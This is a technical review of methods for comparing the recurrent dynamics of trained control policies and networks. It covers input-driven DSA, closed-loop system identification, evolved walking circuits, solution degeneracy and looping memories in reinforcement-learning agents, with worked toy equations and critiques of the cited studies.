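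Random numbers may have worked because the network's own dynamics changed so much during training that the input hardly mattered to the comparison. Or A may have absorbed the effect of the real input in every fit, which would preserve the ranking of distances but make A a poor description of the network. The test can't separate these explanations because it compares InputDSA with itself and has no independent measure of the right answer. It therefore supports using an approximate input to rank stages of one network's training, but gives much weaker support for using one to decide whether a policy contains its own rhythm.

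### What steady walking leaves out

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that separating state from input can be "challenging or intractable" when the two are synchronised or when the input is a linear function of the state. Steady walking comes close to meeting both conditions. The hidden state and the sensor readings follow the same rhythm as the gait, and a delayed record of the hidden state may be enough to predict the sensor readings.

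If a robot takes exactly two strides per second and its policy runs every 20 ms, its motion repeats every 25 policy steps. Without noise, the recording contains only 25 distinct pairs of state and input, however long the robot walks. For the ANYmal policy, with 256 hidden components and 36 sensor readings, each row of A and B together has 292 unknown numbers, so many different pairs of matrices fit such a recording perfectly.

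Reducing the number of dimensions makes the equations solvable but leaves the ambiguity. In the network-and-leg example, the true rule and the oscillator rule both describe the steady cycle, and so does their average:

h(t+1) = 1.43h(t) − 0.5h(t−1) + 0.2s(t)

This third rule would suggest that the network has a damped rhythm of its own, with some contribution from the leg. The real cycle differs from a sine wave by about 2 per cent. That difference would be enough to identify the true rule in a perfect recording, but a small measurement error could hide it. Predictive accuracy, which Huang and colleagues recommend for choosing the rank and the number of delays, doesn't identify the true rule either, because all three rules predict the next step almost equally well.

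Errors in the recorded input then do far more damage than usual. Let the state and the input each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ, and let the recording add an error of variance ε to the input. For a single variable, the formula that Huang and colleagues derive becomes

estimated B / true B = (1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ² + ε)

With ε = 0.1, the estimated input effect is 91 per cent of its true value if the state and input are uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.99 it is only 17 per cent, and most of the missing effect is wrongly attributed to A. A policy that follows its sensors closely would then appear to run independently of them. In a simulator, the experimenter can avoid this error by recording the exact input the policy received, including sensor noise, but using a substitute for that input does not prevent it.

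The method is better suited to the odour-tracking agents that Huang and colleagues also studied, because turbulence breaks the odour into irregular puffs that the agents cannot fully predict.

### Closed-loop identification

Control engineers have worked on this problem for decades, usually to model a machine whose controller they already know. With a policy, the system to identify is instead the network, and the body provides the feedback.

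Dahdah and Forbes (2023), in *Closed-loop Koopman operator approximation*, distinguish two approaches. The *direct* approach, which InputDSA uses, treats the recorded input as if it came from outside the loop. Feedback can bias the resulting model, because random disturbances return through the loop as part of the input. A simulated policy has an advantage, since its memory update is deterministic given the input. The master's thesis *Subspace Identification using Closed-Loop Data* (2009) confirmed in a simulation that standard subspace methods recover the right model from noise-free closed-loop data. But a recurrent policy is nonlinear, and whatever the linear model misses returns through the loop much as a disturbance would.

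The *indirect* approach uses a signal from outside the loop, such as a commanded position, to identify the whole loop, then uses knowledge of one part to work out the other. Dahdah and Forbes developed a version that estimates the whole loop and the unknown part together, and tested it on a real inverted pendulum, which would fall over without its controller. For a walking policy, a varying speed command could serve as the outside signal.

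The indirect approach requires knowing both the outside signal and the regulator (Pelckmans, 2010). In the reversed problem, the regulator is the robot's body. A simulator contains complete equations for the body, but they include foot contacts and other nonlinearities, whereas the method of Dahdah and Forbes assumes that the known part is linear.

Huang and colleagues also cite a review of subspace methods designed for closed loops, *Closed-loop subspace identification methods* (Lovera, 2013). *From closed-loop identification to dynamic networks* describes a related method that uses known external signals to handle sensor noise and correlated disturbances. Such methods can correct bias, but they can't supply variation that is missing from the data because the gait was steady.

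### Breaking the link by experiment

Adding noise is the obvious way to supply that variation. In *Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics with Control (SINDYc)*, Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2016) explain that if the input depends only on the state, no fit can separate its effect from the system's own dynamics. They recommend adding white noise to the input, or an occasional large impulse or step. In their test, a feedback controller acted on the Lorenz equations, a chaotic system with three variables. With noise added to the control signal, their method found the correct equations and predicted the response to a new periodic input. The test was easy in other ways, since they observed the complete state and gave the method a library of terms to choose from.

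For a policy, the experimenter would add the noise to the sensor readings and use the sum as u. Sobolic (2018) describes the equivalent for control signals. Independent noise on each sensor helps separate the sensors' effects. It also produces combinations of readings that no body could generate, such as a joint angle that jumps while the measured joint speed stays at zero, and the policy may respond to these in ways that never matter in use. The noise has to be large enough to reduce the uncertainty in the estimates without changing the gait.

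Random pushes to the robot's body keep the sensor readings physically possible and trigger recovery responses, for which memory mattered most in the ANYmal policy. But the experimenter loses some control over the input. A sideways shove changes the robot's velocity, roll and joint angles together, so their effects on the network may be hard to separate unless the pushes vary in direction and timing. Strong pushes make the robot fall or move the network's state outside the range where one linear model is adequate.

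Replaying recorded observations cuts the loop completely, but it doesn't guarantee useful data. A contracting network soon falls into step with the recording, after which its state and input are synchronised again. The informative part comes earlier. Suppose the experimenter starts the same network from two nearby hidden states and replays the same observations to both. In the linear model, the term B·u is identical in the two runs, so the difference δ between them obeys

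δ(t+1) = A·δ(t)

In the network-and-leg example, δ shrinks by exactly 5 per cent per step, whatever the leg was doing in the recording, so we can find A without estimating B. Replaying the same recording to two policies also removes differences in input from the comparison. However, a recording of one robot's gait may be unfamiliar to the other policy, so it is sensible to replay both policies' recordings to each policy.

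Holding the input constant also isolates A, although the input is never constant during walking. Stepping the input from one constant value to another would reveal B, which has no visible effect until the input changes. A nonlinear network has to be tested at more than one constant value, as in a search for fixed points.

### Gates multiply

All these remedies assume that the model has the right form. InputDSA adds the input's effect to the state's, and Huang and colleagues warn that it may not capture inputs that multiply the state. The gates in an LSTM or a GRU multiply the state by values that depend on the current observation.

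Consider one gated unit whose input is a foot sensor:

h(t+1) = 0.5h(t) when the foot is in the air

h(t+1) = 0.9h(t) when the foot is on the ground

Suppose the foot is on the ground half the time and h is equally often positive and negative for either sensor reading. The best additive model then has A = 0.7 and B = 0. This model wrongly implies that foot contact has no effect on the unit and that h always decays at the same rate. More data would not correct these errors, even with ideal random inputs.

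One remedy is to add products of state and input to the inputs. Dahdah and Forbes cite work in which these *bilinear* terms did better than unmodified inputs for systems where the control signal multiplies a function of the state. In the foot example, the term u·h would describe the unit perfectly. But a product that contains h depends on the state, which makes it harder to separate the input from the state. K would also lose its simple meaning, because the response to a pulse would depend on the state when the pulse arrived.

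An experimenter who has the weights can avoid fitting A and B. The derivatives of the memory update F with respect to the hidden state and the observation give an exact local A and B at every moment of the stride. Feedback through the body does not affect these derivatives, and a gate shows up as a change in A when the foot lands. Each phase of the gait then has its own pair of matrices, and the experimenter has to match these pairs between policies before measuring any distance. The experimenter must also align the whole sequence with a single C, because a separate rotation at each phase could hide differences in how the state moves from one phase to the next.

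## Do separately trained policies for one task reach the same dynamics?

The most direct evidence would come from comparing the update rules of walking policies that differ only in their random seed. The ANYmal comparison by Rush and colleagues comes closest, but it covers only the shape of the hidden activity. Comparisons of update rules come from simpler systems, and the closest of these to a walking robot are small evolved circuits that move a simulated leg.

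### Evolved circuits for walking

Beer, Chiel and Gallagher (1999), in *Evolution and Analysis of Model CPGs for Walking*, analysed large populations of evolved central pattern generators with three, four or five neurons. Three neurons drove the leg, and any others were interneurons, which connect only to other neurons. A pattern generator needs no rhythmic input, so the comparison concerns the circuits' own dynamics rather than a rhythm supplied by the body.

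To compare the circuits, they broke each one down into *dynamical modules*. A module is a group of neurons that jump together from one nearly steady state to another while the input from the rest of the circuit stays roughly constant. Two copies of the single unit from the section on finding fixed points make a small example:

h₁(t+1) = tanh(2h₁(t) − 0.6h₂(t))

h₂(t+1) = tanh(2h₂(t) + 0.6h₁(t))

Each unit can rest at a high or a low value, but it loses its low state when its input rises past 0.53 and its high state when its input falls below −0.53. Suppose h₁ is high and h₂ is low. The input from h₁ to h₂ is then almost 0.6, so h₂ no longer has a low state. It lingers near where that state was, then jumps up while h₁ hardly moves. The input from h₂ to h₁ is now about −0.6, so h₁ falls. This pulls h₂ down, which pushes h₁ back up, and the cycle repeats after just under 60 steps. Each unit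 is a module because it hardly moves while the other jumps.

Beer, Chiel and Gallagher could describe the ten best circuits of each size in this way. The modules had several stable states, and the rhythm came from a closed chain in which one module's jump between states destabilised the next module. Many modules were one-dimensional, and some of those had an identifiable function. In many circuits, the grouping of neurons into modules changed during the cycle. Circuits with more interneurons produced better walking.

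The connections and the properties of the neurons varied a great deal between individual circuits. Beer, Chiel and Gallagher explain this by degeneracy at three stages: different parameters can produce the same dynamics, different dynamics the same behaviour, and different behaviours the same fitness. The two-unit circuit shows how the first stage can arise. If we replace h₂ with −h₂ throughout, the rule becomes

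h₁(t+1) = tanh(2h₁(t) + 0.6h₂(t))

h₂(t+1) = tanh(2h₂(t) − 0.6h₁(t))

The excitatory and inhibitory connections are swapped, but the two circuits are topologically conjugate. A much smaller change in the weights can alter the dynamics more. With couplings of 0.5 instead of 0.6, neither unit can switch the other's state, and the circuit settles into one of four states. The distance between two sets of weights is therefore a poor guide to whether the circuits have similar dynamics.

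The evolved circuits share a type of mechanism. Two circuits can both be closed chains of modules even if the chains have different modules or a different number of links. This is a more specific similarity than both having a limit cycle, but a much weaker one than conjugacy. The finding may not extend to larger networks. Beer, Chiel and Gallagher saw no compelling reason to expect circuits to remain decomposable as the number of interneurons grows, and the ANYmal's LSTM has 128 cells.

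Psujek, Ames and Beer (2006), in *Connection and coordination*, then asked how much the wiring of such a circuit (which neurons connect to which) determines what it does. According to a reader's notes on the paper, enfascination's *Connection and Coordination*, they examined every wiring of up to four neurons and a representative sample for five. Performance fell into three levels (single steps, coordinated steps and well-coordinated steps), and they worked out the conditions for reaching each. The same wiring could still produce many kinds of dynamics.

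Psujek and colleagues also found that, for some wirings, the evolved circuits formed distinct groups that differed in how excitable the neurons were and in which connections were excitatory. Separate runs of evolution can thus reach different parameters even when the wiring is fixed. We would need to compare the groups' dynamics before counting them as different solutions, because some of the differences in connection sign could be relabellings like the swap of h₂ for −h₂.

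### Fifteen agents that follow a smell

The pattern generators did not need sensory input. The best comparison so far of policies that do is the InputDSA study, in which Huang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train 15 agents to find the source of an odour. Each agent steers a simulated fly through a two-dimensional arena where wind carries puffs of odour away from the source. The agent senses only the wind direction and the odour at its current position, and it chooses how fast to turn and move forward. Its memory is a vanilla RNN. To do well, it has to react quickly to a puff and remember something between puffs.

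Huang and colleagues tested each agent in 200 episodes. The five best found the source in 20 to 65 per cent of them, and the five worst never found it. They compared the agents within and between these two groups. The successful agents were significantly more similar to one another in their input-driven dynamics than the failed agents were, and the two groups were clearly separate in these dynamics. The groups did not differ significantly in their intrinsic dynamics. The success rates and both results are the same in the first preprint and in the version published at the ICLR conference in 2026.

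The successful agents were therefore similar in how their senses act on their memory. In the abstract, Huang and colleagues describe the high-performing networks more broadly as "dynamically similar to one another". A reader could take this to mean that the recurrent dynamics had also converged, but the study gives no significant evidence of that. It also doesn't show that the recurrent dynamics were equally varied in both groups, because a moderate difference could easily go undetected in a sample of five agents.

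The singular values of the fitted matrix B, which measure how strongly the input acts along different directions of the hidden state, fell off more slowly in the successful agents. This suggests that sensory input could directly influence more of those directions. When Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison with DMDc, an older least-squares method, they found a similar pattern in the input-driven dynamics but not in the intrinsic dynamics. The result about the input therefore depends less on the fitting method than the result about the intrinsic dynamics.

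Each group has only five agents, which make ten pairs. Every agent belongs to four of those pairs, so one unusual agent could make the failed group look diverse. A stricter test would reassign whole agents to the two groups at random. Ten agents can be divided into two labelled groups of five in 252 ways, enough to detect a strong effect. Including the five agents in the middle would also show whether similarity rises steadily with performance or only differs between agents that learned the task and those that did not.

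The failed agents might also look diverse because their input effects are harder to estimate. An agent that flies out of the plume rarely smells anything, so its recording contains little information about how odour affects its memory. Suppose the odour is either present or absent, and a successful agent detects it in a quarter of its time steps but a failed agent in only one per cent. The variance of the odour signal is then 0.19 for the successful agent and 0.01 for the failed one. If their recordings have the same length and similar noise, the variance of the error in the fitted odour effect is about 19 times larger for the failed agent. InputDSA squares the differences between the fitted effects, so two failed agents with identical responses to odour could appear 19 times further apart than two successful ones.

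Control engineers call an input *persistently exciting* if it varies enough to determine the model. Huang and colleagues checked this for the rat brain recordings in the same paper but report no such check for the odour agents. They suggest measuring estimation error by splitting one system's recording in half and comparing the halves. If the two halves of a failed agent's recording differed as much as two different failed agents, the measured diversity among failed agents would be mostly estimation error.

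### 3,400 networks and one oscillating task

Fifteen agents are too few to show what makes separately trained networks more or less alike. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 3,400 networks on four tasks, with 50 random initialisations in each condition. The tasks were remembering the latest pulse on each of several channels, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, tracking a position from speed and direction, and generating sine waves. Training was supervised, and the networks had no body, so their outputs did not affect their inputs. They are therefore indirect evidence about control policies, but they avoid the problem of feedback.

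The sine-wave task is the most relevant to walking. As in Sussillo and Barak's version, a constant input sets the frequency, so the network has to generate the rhythm itself. Huang and colleagues describe the solution as a separate limit cycle for each frequency. The training trials would not guarantee this, because the slowest wave completes only one cycle in a 100-step trial, and a long transient would be enough to produce that. Huang and colleagues also tested the networks on trials twice as long, which partly checks whether the rhythm persists.

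They measured degeneracy at three levels. For dynamics, they averaged the DSA distance over all pairs of networks. For weights, they took the difference between two recurrent weight matrices after renumbering the units to make them match as closely as possible. For behaviour, they measured how much the networks' errors varied when the trial or the delay was twice as long as in training. They then changed four factors:

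| Factor increased | Dynamics | Weights | Errors under longer trials or delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Network size | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Regularisation | More alike | More alike | More alike |

Huang and colleagues varied task complexity mostly by changing the number of channels. In the sine-wave task, each extra channel gave the network another frequency input and another wave to produce. As they added channels, the networks' dynamics became more alike, but their weights differed more. They found both trends again when they repeated this part of the study with GRUs.

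*Feature learning* is the extent to which training changes a network's internal activity. Huang and colleagues controlled it by rescaling the output and the learning rate. Networks with weaker feature learning relied more on the random features they started with. Their weights changed less, but their dynamics differed more from one another because each network had started with different features. In the sine-wave task, stronger feature learning made errors on longer trials larger and more varied. Two policies could likewise have similar dynamics during ordinary walking but respond differently to a situation outside their training.

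The effect of size depends on how the networks are scaled. Making an ordinary network wider tends to weaken feature learning, which can make the dynamics less alike. When Huang and colleagues held the feature-learning setting constant, larger networks became more alike on every task, including sine waves. Simply doubling the size of an LSTM may not have the same effect. Regularisation penalties that favoured sparse weights or low-rank weight matrices also made the sine-wave networks more alike.

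Networks trained on the same task, with the same architecture and training method, still differed measurably in their dynamics when they started from different weights. Huang and colleagues estimated how much distance noise alone would produce by comparing two sets of trials from the same network. In the sine-wave task, the 95 per cent intervals for these distances lay between about 0.05 and 0.10. Across the tasks, the distances between separately trained networks were on average about ten times larger than those within a network.

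This does not necessarily conflict with the near-zero distances that Ostrow and colleagues found between networks trained on the three-bit memory task, because a distance can be small on the DSA scale and still be far above the noise. In Huang and colleagues' version of that task, the noise level was about 0.01, so a distance ten times larger would still be only about 0.1. The two studies used different DSA settings, so their values cannot be compared exactly.

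Nonlinear relabellings of the kind that Godara and colleagues studied are one possible source of the remaining distance between the sine-wave networks. Differences in stride rate complicate comparisons of walking policies, but they have no equivalent here because the networks all had to produce the same frequencies. A feature-by-feature comparison would help to settle whether the networks are conjugate despite this distance.

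Differences in how well the networks had learned might also contribute, but they are unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Huang and colleagues argue against this explanation because the spread in final training error did not follow the four factors consistently. For sine waves, the spread fell slightly as they added channels, from 9.9 to 8.7 per cent of the mean, and as the networks grew, from 17.8 to 16.4 per cent. But it rose from 3.5 to 11.7 per cent with stronger feature learning, even though the dynamics became more alike.

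The extra channels in this study were independent copies of one simple task, so its results may not mean that a complex task like walking pushes policies towards the same dynamics. A robot's legs have to move in coordination, and there may be several good ways to coordinate them. Huang and colleagues say future work should look at tasks with several qualitatively different solutions, to see whether any factor favours one of them. Locomotion, with its different gaits, would be an obvious case.

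### Rhythms and reaches in animals

Different biological neural circuits can produce similar rhythms. In 2004, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a circuit in the crustacean stomach, in which three types of neuron fire in a fixed order. They varied the connection strengths and the properties of the neurons. More than 400,000 versions produced a rhythm within the range recorded from real animals, and these versions had widely different parameters.

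Like the evolved walking circuits, this supports the conclusion that similar activity does not imply similar parameters. It leaves open whether the circuits share the same dynamics, because Prinz and colleagues selected them for the timing of their normal rhythm, not for how they recover from a disturbance. Later experiments by Marder's group found that individual crabs' rhythms were similar at ordinary temperatures but broke down in different ways at extreme ones.

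Mostafa Safaie and colleagues (2023) recorded from the motor cortex of monkeys and mice and reduced each animal's activity to a few *latent* dimensions, which are combinations of neurons that vary together. After alignment, the latent activity of different animals of the same species was so similar during similar movements that a decoder trained on one animal could predict the movements of another. The similarity also held while monkeys were planning a movement, before moving.

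They aligned the animals' recordings by *canonical correlation analysis* (CCA). Let X and Y be the two recordings, with one row per time point and one column per latent dimension. CCA finds the weights a and b that maximize the correlation between Xa and Yb. It then repeats this for further pairs that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. A stretch, rotation or other invertible linear change to either recording doesn't affect the correlations.

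CCA does not use the order of the time points. Shuffling the rows of X and Y in the same way would remove any meaningful dynamics from the recordings but leave the correlations unchanged. In the degeneracy study, Huang and colleagues make this point about SVCCA, a related method that treats each moment as an independent sample. When they varied the four factors in the table, the SVCCA distances did not consistently follow the DSA distances.

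Still, we can learn something about dynamics from a very good alignment. If every canonical correlation equals 1, each recording is a linear transformation of the other at every moment, so any linear rule that predicts one also predicts the other after the same transformation. The alignment does not determine what either system would do away from the recorded path, or how much of the path was due to its inputs.

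Even the first part is easy to satisfy for a steady gait. The main component of a smooth stride is a sine and a cosine at the stride frequency, and any two policies whose hidden states contain both will have two canonical correlations of 1 once their strides are lined up. Short recordings also inflate the correlations. An averaged stride might contain only 25 time points, and if we keep ten dimensions from each policy, the first canonical correlation will typically be above 0.9 even when we replace all the values with random numbers. Comparing many speeds, turns and recoveries from pushes would be a much harder test.

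### Does similar behaviour explain the similarity?

Agents that perform a task well often behave alike, and agents that behave alike receive similar inputs. These inputs can make their hidden activity similar even if the networks process them differently. Take two hidden units that receive the same sine wave u, which repeats every 25 steps:

h(t+1) = 0.5h(t) + u(t)

g(t+1) = 0.99g(t) + u(t)

Both units settle into sine waves with a period of 25 steps. With one delay, each recording yields a sine and a cosine, so CCA finds a perfect alignment. DSA also gives a distance of zero, because the same linear rule predicts both waves. However, a disturbance to the first unit decays by 99 per cent within seven steps, while 78 per cent of it remains in the second after a full period. In a robot, this could be the difference between a policy that reacts only to the present and one that is still affected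 by the last push.

Linear fits to identical networks can also differ because the agents behave differently. Consider the unit h(t+1) = tanh(0.5h(t) + u(t)). If u stays close to 0, a linear fit gives A = 0.5 and B = 1. If u stays close to 2, the unit is nearly saturated, and the fit gives A of about 0.01 and B of about 0.03. An agent that finds the odour plume and one that loses it might similarly operate in different ranges of the same nonlinear function, so part of the separation between the successful and failed agents could come from where they flew.

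Safaie and colleagues concluded from tests on artificial networks that similar behaviour was necessary but not sufficient for latent activity to be preserved, so networks could behave alike without their activity aligning. Similar movements alone therefore do not explain the alignment between animals, which they suggest reflects the constraints that evolution has placed on brain development. Policies trained from different seeds share an architecture and training method, which could constrain them in a comparable way, but they have no common developmental history.

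An experimenter could control for differences in input by recording what each odour agent sensed and playing every recording to all the others. If the failed agents still differed more from one another than the successful ones did, the difference would have to come from the networks.

Replay equalizes the inputs but makes the shared input even stronger. In the example above, the two units look alike because they already receive the same sine wave. The experimenter also has to measure something that the input does not determine. The paired runs in the previous section, which start one network from two hidden states, would distinguish the two units.

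A second control is to match behaviour. The experimenter could compare two agents only on episodes in which they followed similar paths and met similar amounts of odour, instead of comparing all successful agents with all failed ones. With 105 pairs among the 15 agents, the experimenter could also test whether good agents are more alike than their behaviour alone would predict. For walking policies, matching behaviour means matching stride frequencies and footfalls as well as the commanded speed. However, some differences in behaviour may result from the dynamics, and matching removes those too.

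Untrained networks provide a third comparison. They should have the same architecture as the trained networks, draw their weights from the same initial distribution, and receive the same recorded inputs. If the trained networks are no more alike than the untrained ones, there is no evidence that training made them more similar.

The odour study shows why this baseline matters. Huang and colleagues compared the agents every 20 training updates and report that the input-driven dynamics became less similar within both groups, although the successful agents ended up more consistent than the failed ones. Taken literally, this means that the successful agents were less alike at the end of training than near the start. Training may have moved them apart less than it did the failed agents, without drawing them towards a common solution.

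## Do different architectures and training methods lead to the same dynamics?

Policies that differ only in their random seed share an architecture and a training method, either of which could make their dynamics similar. Researchers can test this by changing either one while keeping the task the same. If a property of the dynamics remains after the change, the task probably explains it.

*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (Niru Maheswaranathan, Alex Williams and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known evidence that some dynamical properties persist across architectures. The networks it studied had no body to control and were trained by supervised learning, so they are indirect evidence about control policies.

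### Thousands of networks on three tasks

Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained vanilla RNNs, GRUs, LSTMs and a simpler gated network called the update-gate RNN. They combined each architecture with two activation functions (tanh and ReLU), three sizes and four strengths of a penalty on large weights, for 96 combinations. They trained each combination with 30 seeds, giving 2,880 networks per task. The tasks were the three-bit memory, sine waves at a commanded frequency, and *context-dependent integration*, in which the network receives two noisy signals and keeps a running total of the one a cue selects.

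The geometry of the hidden activity differed systematically between architectures and between activation functions. To compare the dynamics on the memory task, the researchers represented each network as a graph whose nodes were its fixed points. They started the network 100 times from states very close to each fixed point and recorded how often it ended up at each of the others. They matched fixed points across networks by the output each produced. The resulting graphs were very similar across all architectures.

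This method only works if two networks have the same number of fixed points, which Maheswaranathan and colleagues describe as its one major limitation. They discarded the networks that didn't have the most common number of fixed points, less than 10 per cent of the population. If the searches found every fixed point, the discarded networks were not conjugate to the rest, so the comparison left out the clearest exceptions to universality. Some of these exceptions may have been trivial, since a small shift in a constant input can remove two fixed points while barely changing the dynamics.

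### One fixed point inside every sine wave

The sine-wave task is the closest of the three to walking. Trials lasted 500 steps, with frequencies from 0.01 to 0.05 cycles per step, so the networks had to complete 5 to 25 cycles. LSTMs with ReLU units did not learn the task well enough to include.

In the others, the hidden state moved around a circle in roughly two dimensions, and the circles for different frequencies were stacked along a third. Each constant input produced one fixed point, in the middle of the circle. As in Sussillo and Barak's network, this point had one unstable pair of complex eigenvalues, and their angle predicted the frequency of the wave well. The instability was slight in every architecture. The small prediction errors differed by architecture, which suggests that the nonlinear terms contribute more to the rhythm in some than in others.

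Some of this agreement follows from mathematics. Any closed orbit of a smooth flow confined to a plane must have a fixed point inside it. The scores used earlier to check the ANYmal's fixed points also have to add up to 1 in a network whose activity stays bounded, and a single fixed point with one unstable complex pair has a score of 1. This is therefore the simplest arrangement that allows a rhythm, and nearly any network that oscillates in a plane would have something like it, whatever its architecture.

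The cycles could still differ. Maheswaranathan and colleagues did not compare Floquet multipliers, so a GRU and a vanilla RNN might recover from a disturbance at very different rates. The graph comparison is also weaker for this task. Each input has only one fixed point, which leaves no paths between fixed points to compare, so the researchers linked fixed points that were nearest neighbours, including those for different inputs. If the fixed point moves along a smooth curve as the commanded frequency rises, the graph is a chain in every network.

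### Does the task force the common solution?

On the integration task, every architecture stored the running total along a line of slow points. However, the graphs for this task grouped by activation function, though not strongly by architecture. The vanilla RNNs stored the total in a single direction with an eigenvalue of about 1, while the gated networks spread it over many such directions.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues wrote only of "hints of universality", but *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) cites their study as showing that networks trained on the same task "converge to dynamically equivalent solutions". A shared graph of fixed points is a weaker result, because networks with the same graph can still differ in their recovery rates and in their behavior far from the fixed points.

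Tolmachev and Engel (2025) found in *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* that the activation function affects the arrangement of fixed points as well as the geometry, and that networks with different activation functions solve tasks with qualitatively different circuits. The networks also responded differently to inputs unlike those in training. Similarly, two walking policies with different activation functions might behave alike on ordinary ground but react differently to an unfamiliar shove.

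Even when all ordinarily trained networks develop the same dynamics, the task may allow other solutions. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, trained 40 networks on context-dependent integration, with ten seeds at each of four initial weight scales. All 40 developed the usual lines of slow points. Qian and Pehlevan then trained a new network on the same task with an added penalty, which was larger the better a linear function of the new network's activity predicted an ordinary network's activity. They excluded the directions that drive the output from this comparison, because two networks with the same output must agree there.

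The penalty measured how well the new network's activity predicted the old network's. This direction matters because, under the reverse measure, the new network could have lowered its penalty by copying the ordinary solution in a few directions and adding a lot of irrelevant activity that the old network's activity couldn't predict.

The penalised network solved the task with oscillations. It had unstable fixed points but did not use them to hold the total. Its DSA distance from the ordinary networks was far greater than their distances from one another. On the three-bit task, penalised networks kept the memories without relying on fixed-point attractors. Some of these unusual solutions did better than the ordinary ones under difficult or unfamiliar conditions.

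So neither task requires memories to sit at fixed points. Ordinary training favours simple dynamics, and Qian and Pehlevan attribute the agreement between standard networks to this bias. Nobody is likely to train a walking policy with their penalty, but the result means that if a hundred policies share a mechanism, the cause may be a bias in their shared training method rather than a requirement of the task.

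Training that is less artificial can also produce more than one solution. Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues trained 35,000 recurrent networks on short-term memory and found two mechanisms, one based on slow points and the other on limit cycles. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, some of the variety arises because the training objective only required rhythms within broad frequency bands, one of them from 14 to 29 Hz, so networks could place the peak at different frequencies within a band. Similarly, a robot rewarded for walking at a certain speed can reach it with short, fast strides or long, slow ones.

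### Looping memories in mazes and video games

Li and colleagues make the broadest claim about policies that act in an environment. They compared vanilla RNNs, GRUs and Mamba networks trained with either PPO or *evolution strategies*, which try many random changes to the weights and move towards the ones that score better.

Some agents had to cross mazes on a 10×10 grid while seeing only the 3×3 cells around them. Others played games from Procgen, a set of video games with randomly generated levels. Each agent played the same maze or level several times in a row. It returned to the start for each new episode but kept its hidden state, so it could use what it had learned in earlier episodes.

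After a few episodes, the trained agents settled on a route and repeated it, and their hidden states then traced closed loops. Li and colleagues show this for eight games, all three architectures and both training methods. The start and end of a lap were about 0.00001 apart in the full hidden state, so the loops are not an artifact of plotting in two dimensions. When the researchers disturbed the hidden state, it usually returned to its loop.

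They also measured the finite-time Lyapunov indicator, the average growth rate of a small gap between two runs. It was mostly negative in trained agents and positive in untrained ones. They report it for three settings: a GRU trained by evolution strategies on mazes, a GRU trained by PPO on the game Jumper, and a Mamba network trained by PPO on Jumper. The two Jumper agents differ only in architecture. The two GRUs differ in both task and training method, so this measurement does not isolate the effect of the training method.

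Li and colleagues attribute the loops to periodic forcing. An agent that repeats its route receives the same observations in every episode. If its memory update is a contraction, its hidden state converges to a path that repeats once per episode, with the episode playing the same role as the clock in the clock-driven unit.

In Bossfight and Bigfish, enemies or fish move independently of the agent, so the observations do not repeat closely and the explanation should work least well. Disturbing the hidden state in these games led to much longer excursions, which supports the explanation, although some runs partly settled again.

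### What do the resets contribute?

Li and colleagues argue that resets create an opportunity for a cycle but do not guarantee one that sustains itself. For that, the hidden state has to produce the actions that lead to the same observations again. They are replying to the objection that resets make the loops trivial, since the environment returns the agent to the start and its memory repeats because everything else does.

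They tested this with the replay check described earlier, starting a GRU from 100,000 random hidden states and replaying one recorded sequence of observations for 1,000 steps. Many stable paths produced the wrong actions, and those that passed formed a few tight clusters. No stable paths passed in untrained networks.

The reply is correct but incomplete. In the mazes, the reset is also triggered by the agent reaching the goal, not by an external clock. An agent that loses three steps in one episode starts the next one three steps later, and the delay persists, as it would in any self-sustained closed loop. It is reasonable to call the combined motion of agent and maze a limit cycle.

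But a network with no oscillator can pass the same check. An agent that always saw its exact position and chose each move from that alone would pass, because it would repeat its route in every episode. An untrained network fails the check because it cannot solve the maze.

The comparison with Mamba makes the same point more sharply. In the standard form of Mamba, each component of the hidden state in a layer follows a rule of the form

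h(t+1) = a(u(t)) · h(t) + b(u(t)), with a between 0 and 1

where u is the input to that layer. If two copies receive the same inputs, the difference between them is multiplied by a at every step, whatever the weights. Under a constant input, the first layer settles to a fixed point. The second layer then receives a constant input and settles too, and so on up the stack. A standard Mamba network cannot produce a rhythm by itself, yet its hidden state looped like the others. The loops that the architectures share therefore can't be evidence of a shared internal oscillator.

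A gap between two standard Mamba networks shrinks if they receive the same inputs, even before training. The positive indicator in the untrained Mamba agent must therefore come from the environment, presumably because a slightly different memory leads to a different action and then to different observations. Training made the combination of agent and game stable, but the untrained network was not chaotic on its own.

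The search from random states may have revealed a difference between architectures. The 100,000 states ended on many paths, whereas they would all have ended on the same one if the GRU contracted everywhere. The GRU therefore has several stable responses to one sequence of observations, and its earlier state determines which one it follows. A standard Mamba network has only one, although components with *a* close to 1 might take a long time to reach it. Li and colleagues illustrate the search only for a GRU. Running it on both architectures would show whether networks with similar loops have different dynamics.

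Their check of the eigenvalues along a maze agent's loop is also weaker than it looks. They treated the memory update as continuous motion with velocity tanh(Wh + b) − h and found that all the eigenvalues had negative real parts. That is the wrong condition for a network that updates in steps. The network-and-leg example has eigenvalues of 0.95 ± 0.4i, so its deviations grow, but subtracting 1 gives −0.05 ± 0.4i, which would pass this check.

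### Similar routes and similar loops

Li and colleagues also claim that the arrangement of the loops mirrors that of the agent's behaviours. They turned each route into an image that was brightest along the route and faded with distance from it, and represented each loop by its average hidden state. They then used canonical correlation analysis to compare the images with the averages, with 20,000 mazes or levels per setting. The correlations stayed above 0.7 in all ten dimensions they examined.

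As a control, they generated random hidden states that would produce the same actions as the trained agent. With these states, the correlations collapsed after three dimensions. This control is too easy to beat because its states are drawn independently at each step, apart from the constraint on the action. Averaging over a route therefore removes most of the noise and leaves little more than the share of each action. A maze agent has four possible moves, and their shares must add up to 1, so only three can vary independently and we would expect about three dimensions of correlation.

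An untrained recurrent network that receives the recorded observations would be a fairer control. Similar routes pass through similar surroundings, so even a network with random weights could produce similar average states. On their integration task, Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that the correlation between a trained and an untrained network was sometimes higher than between two trained networks with different activation functions.

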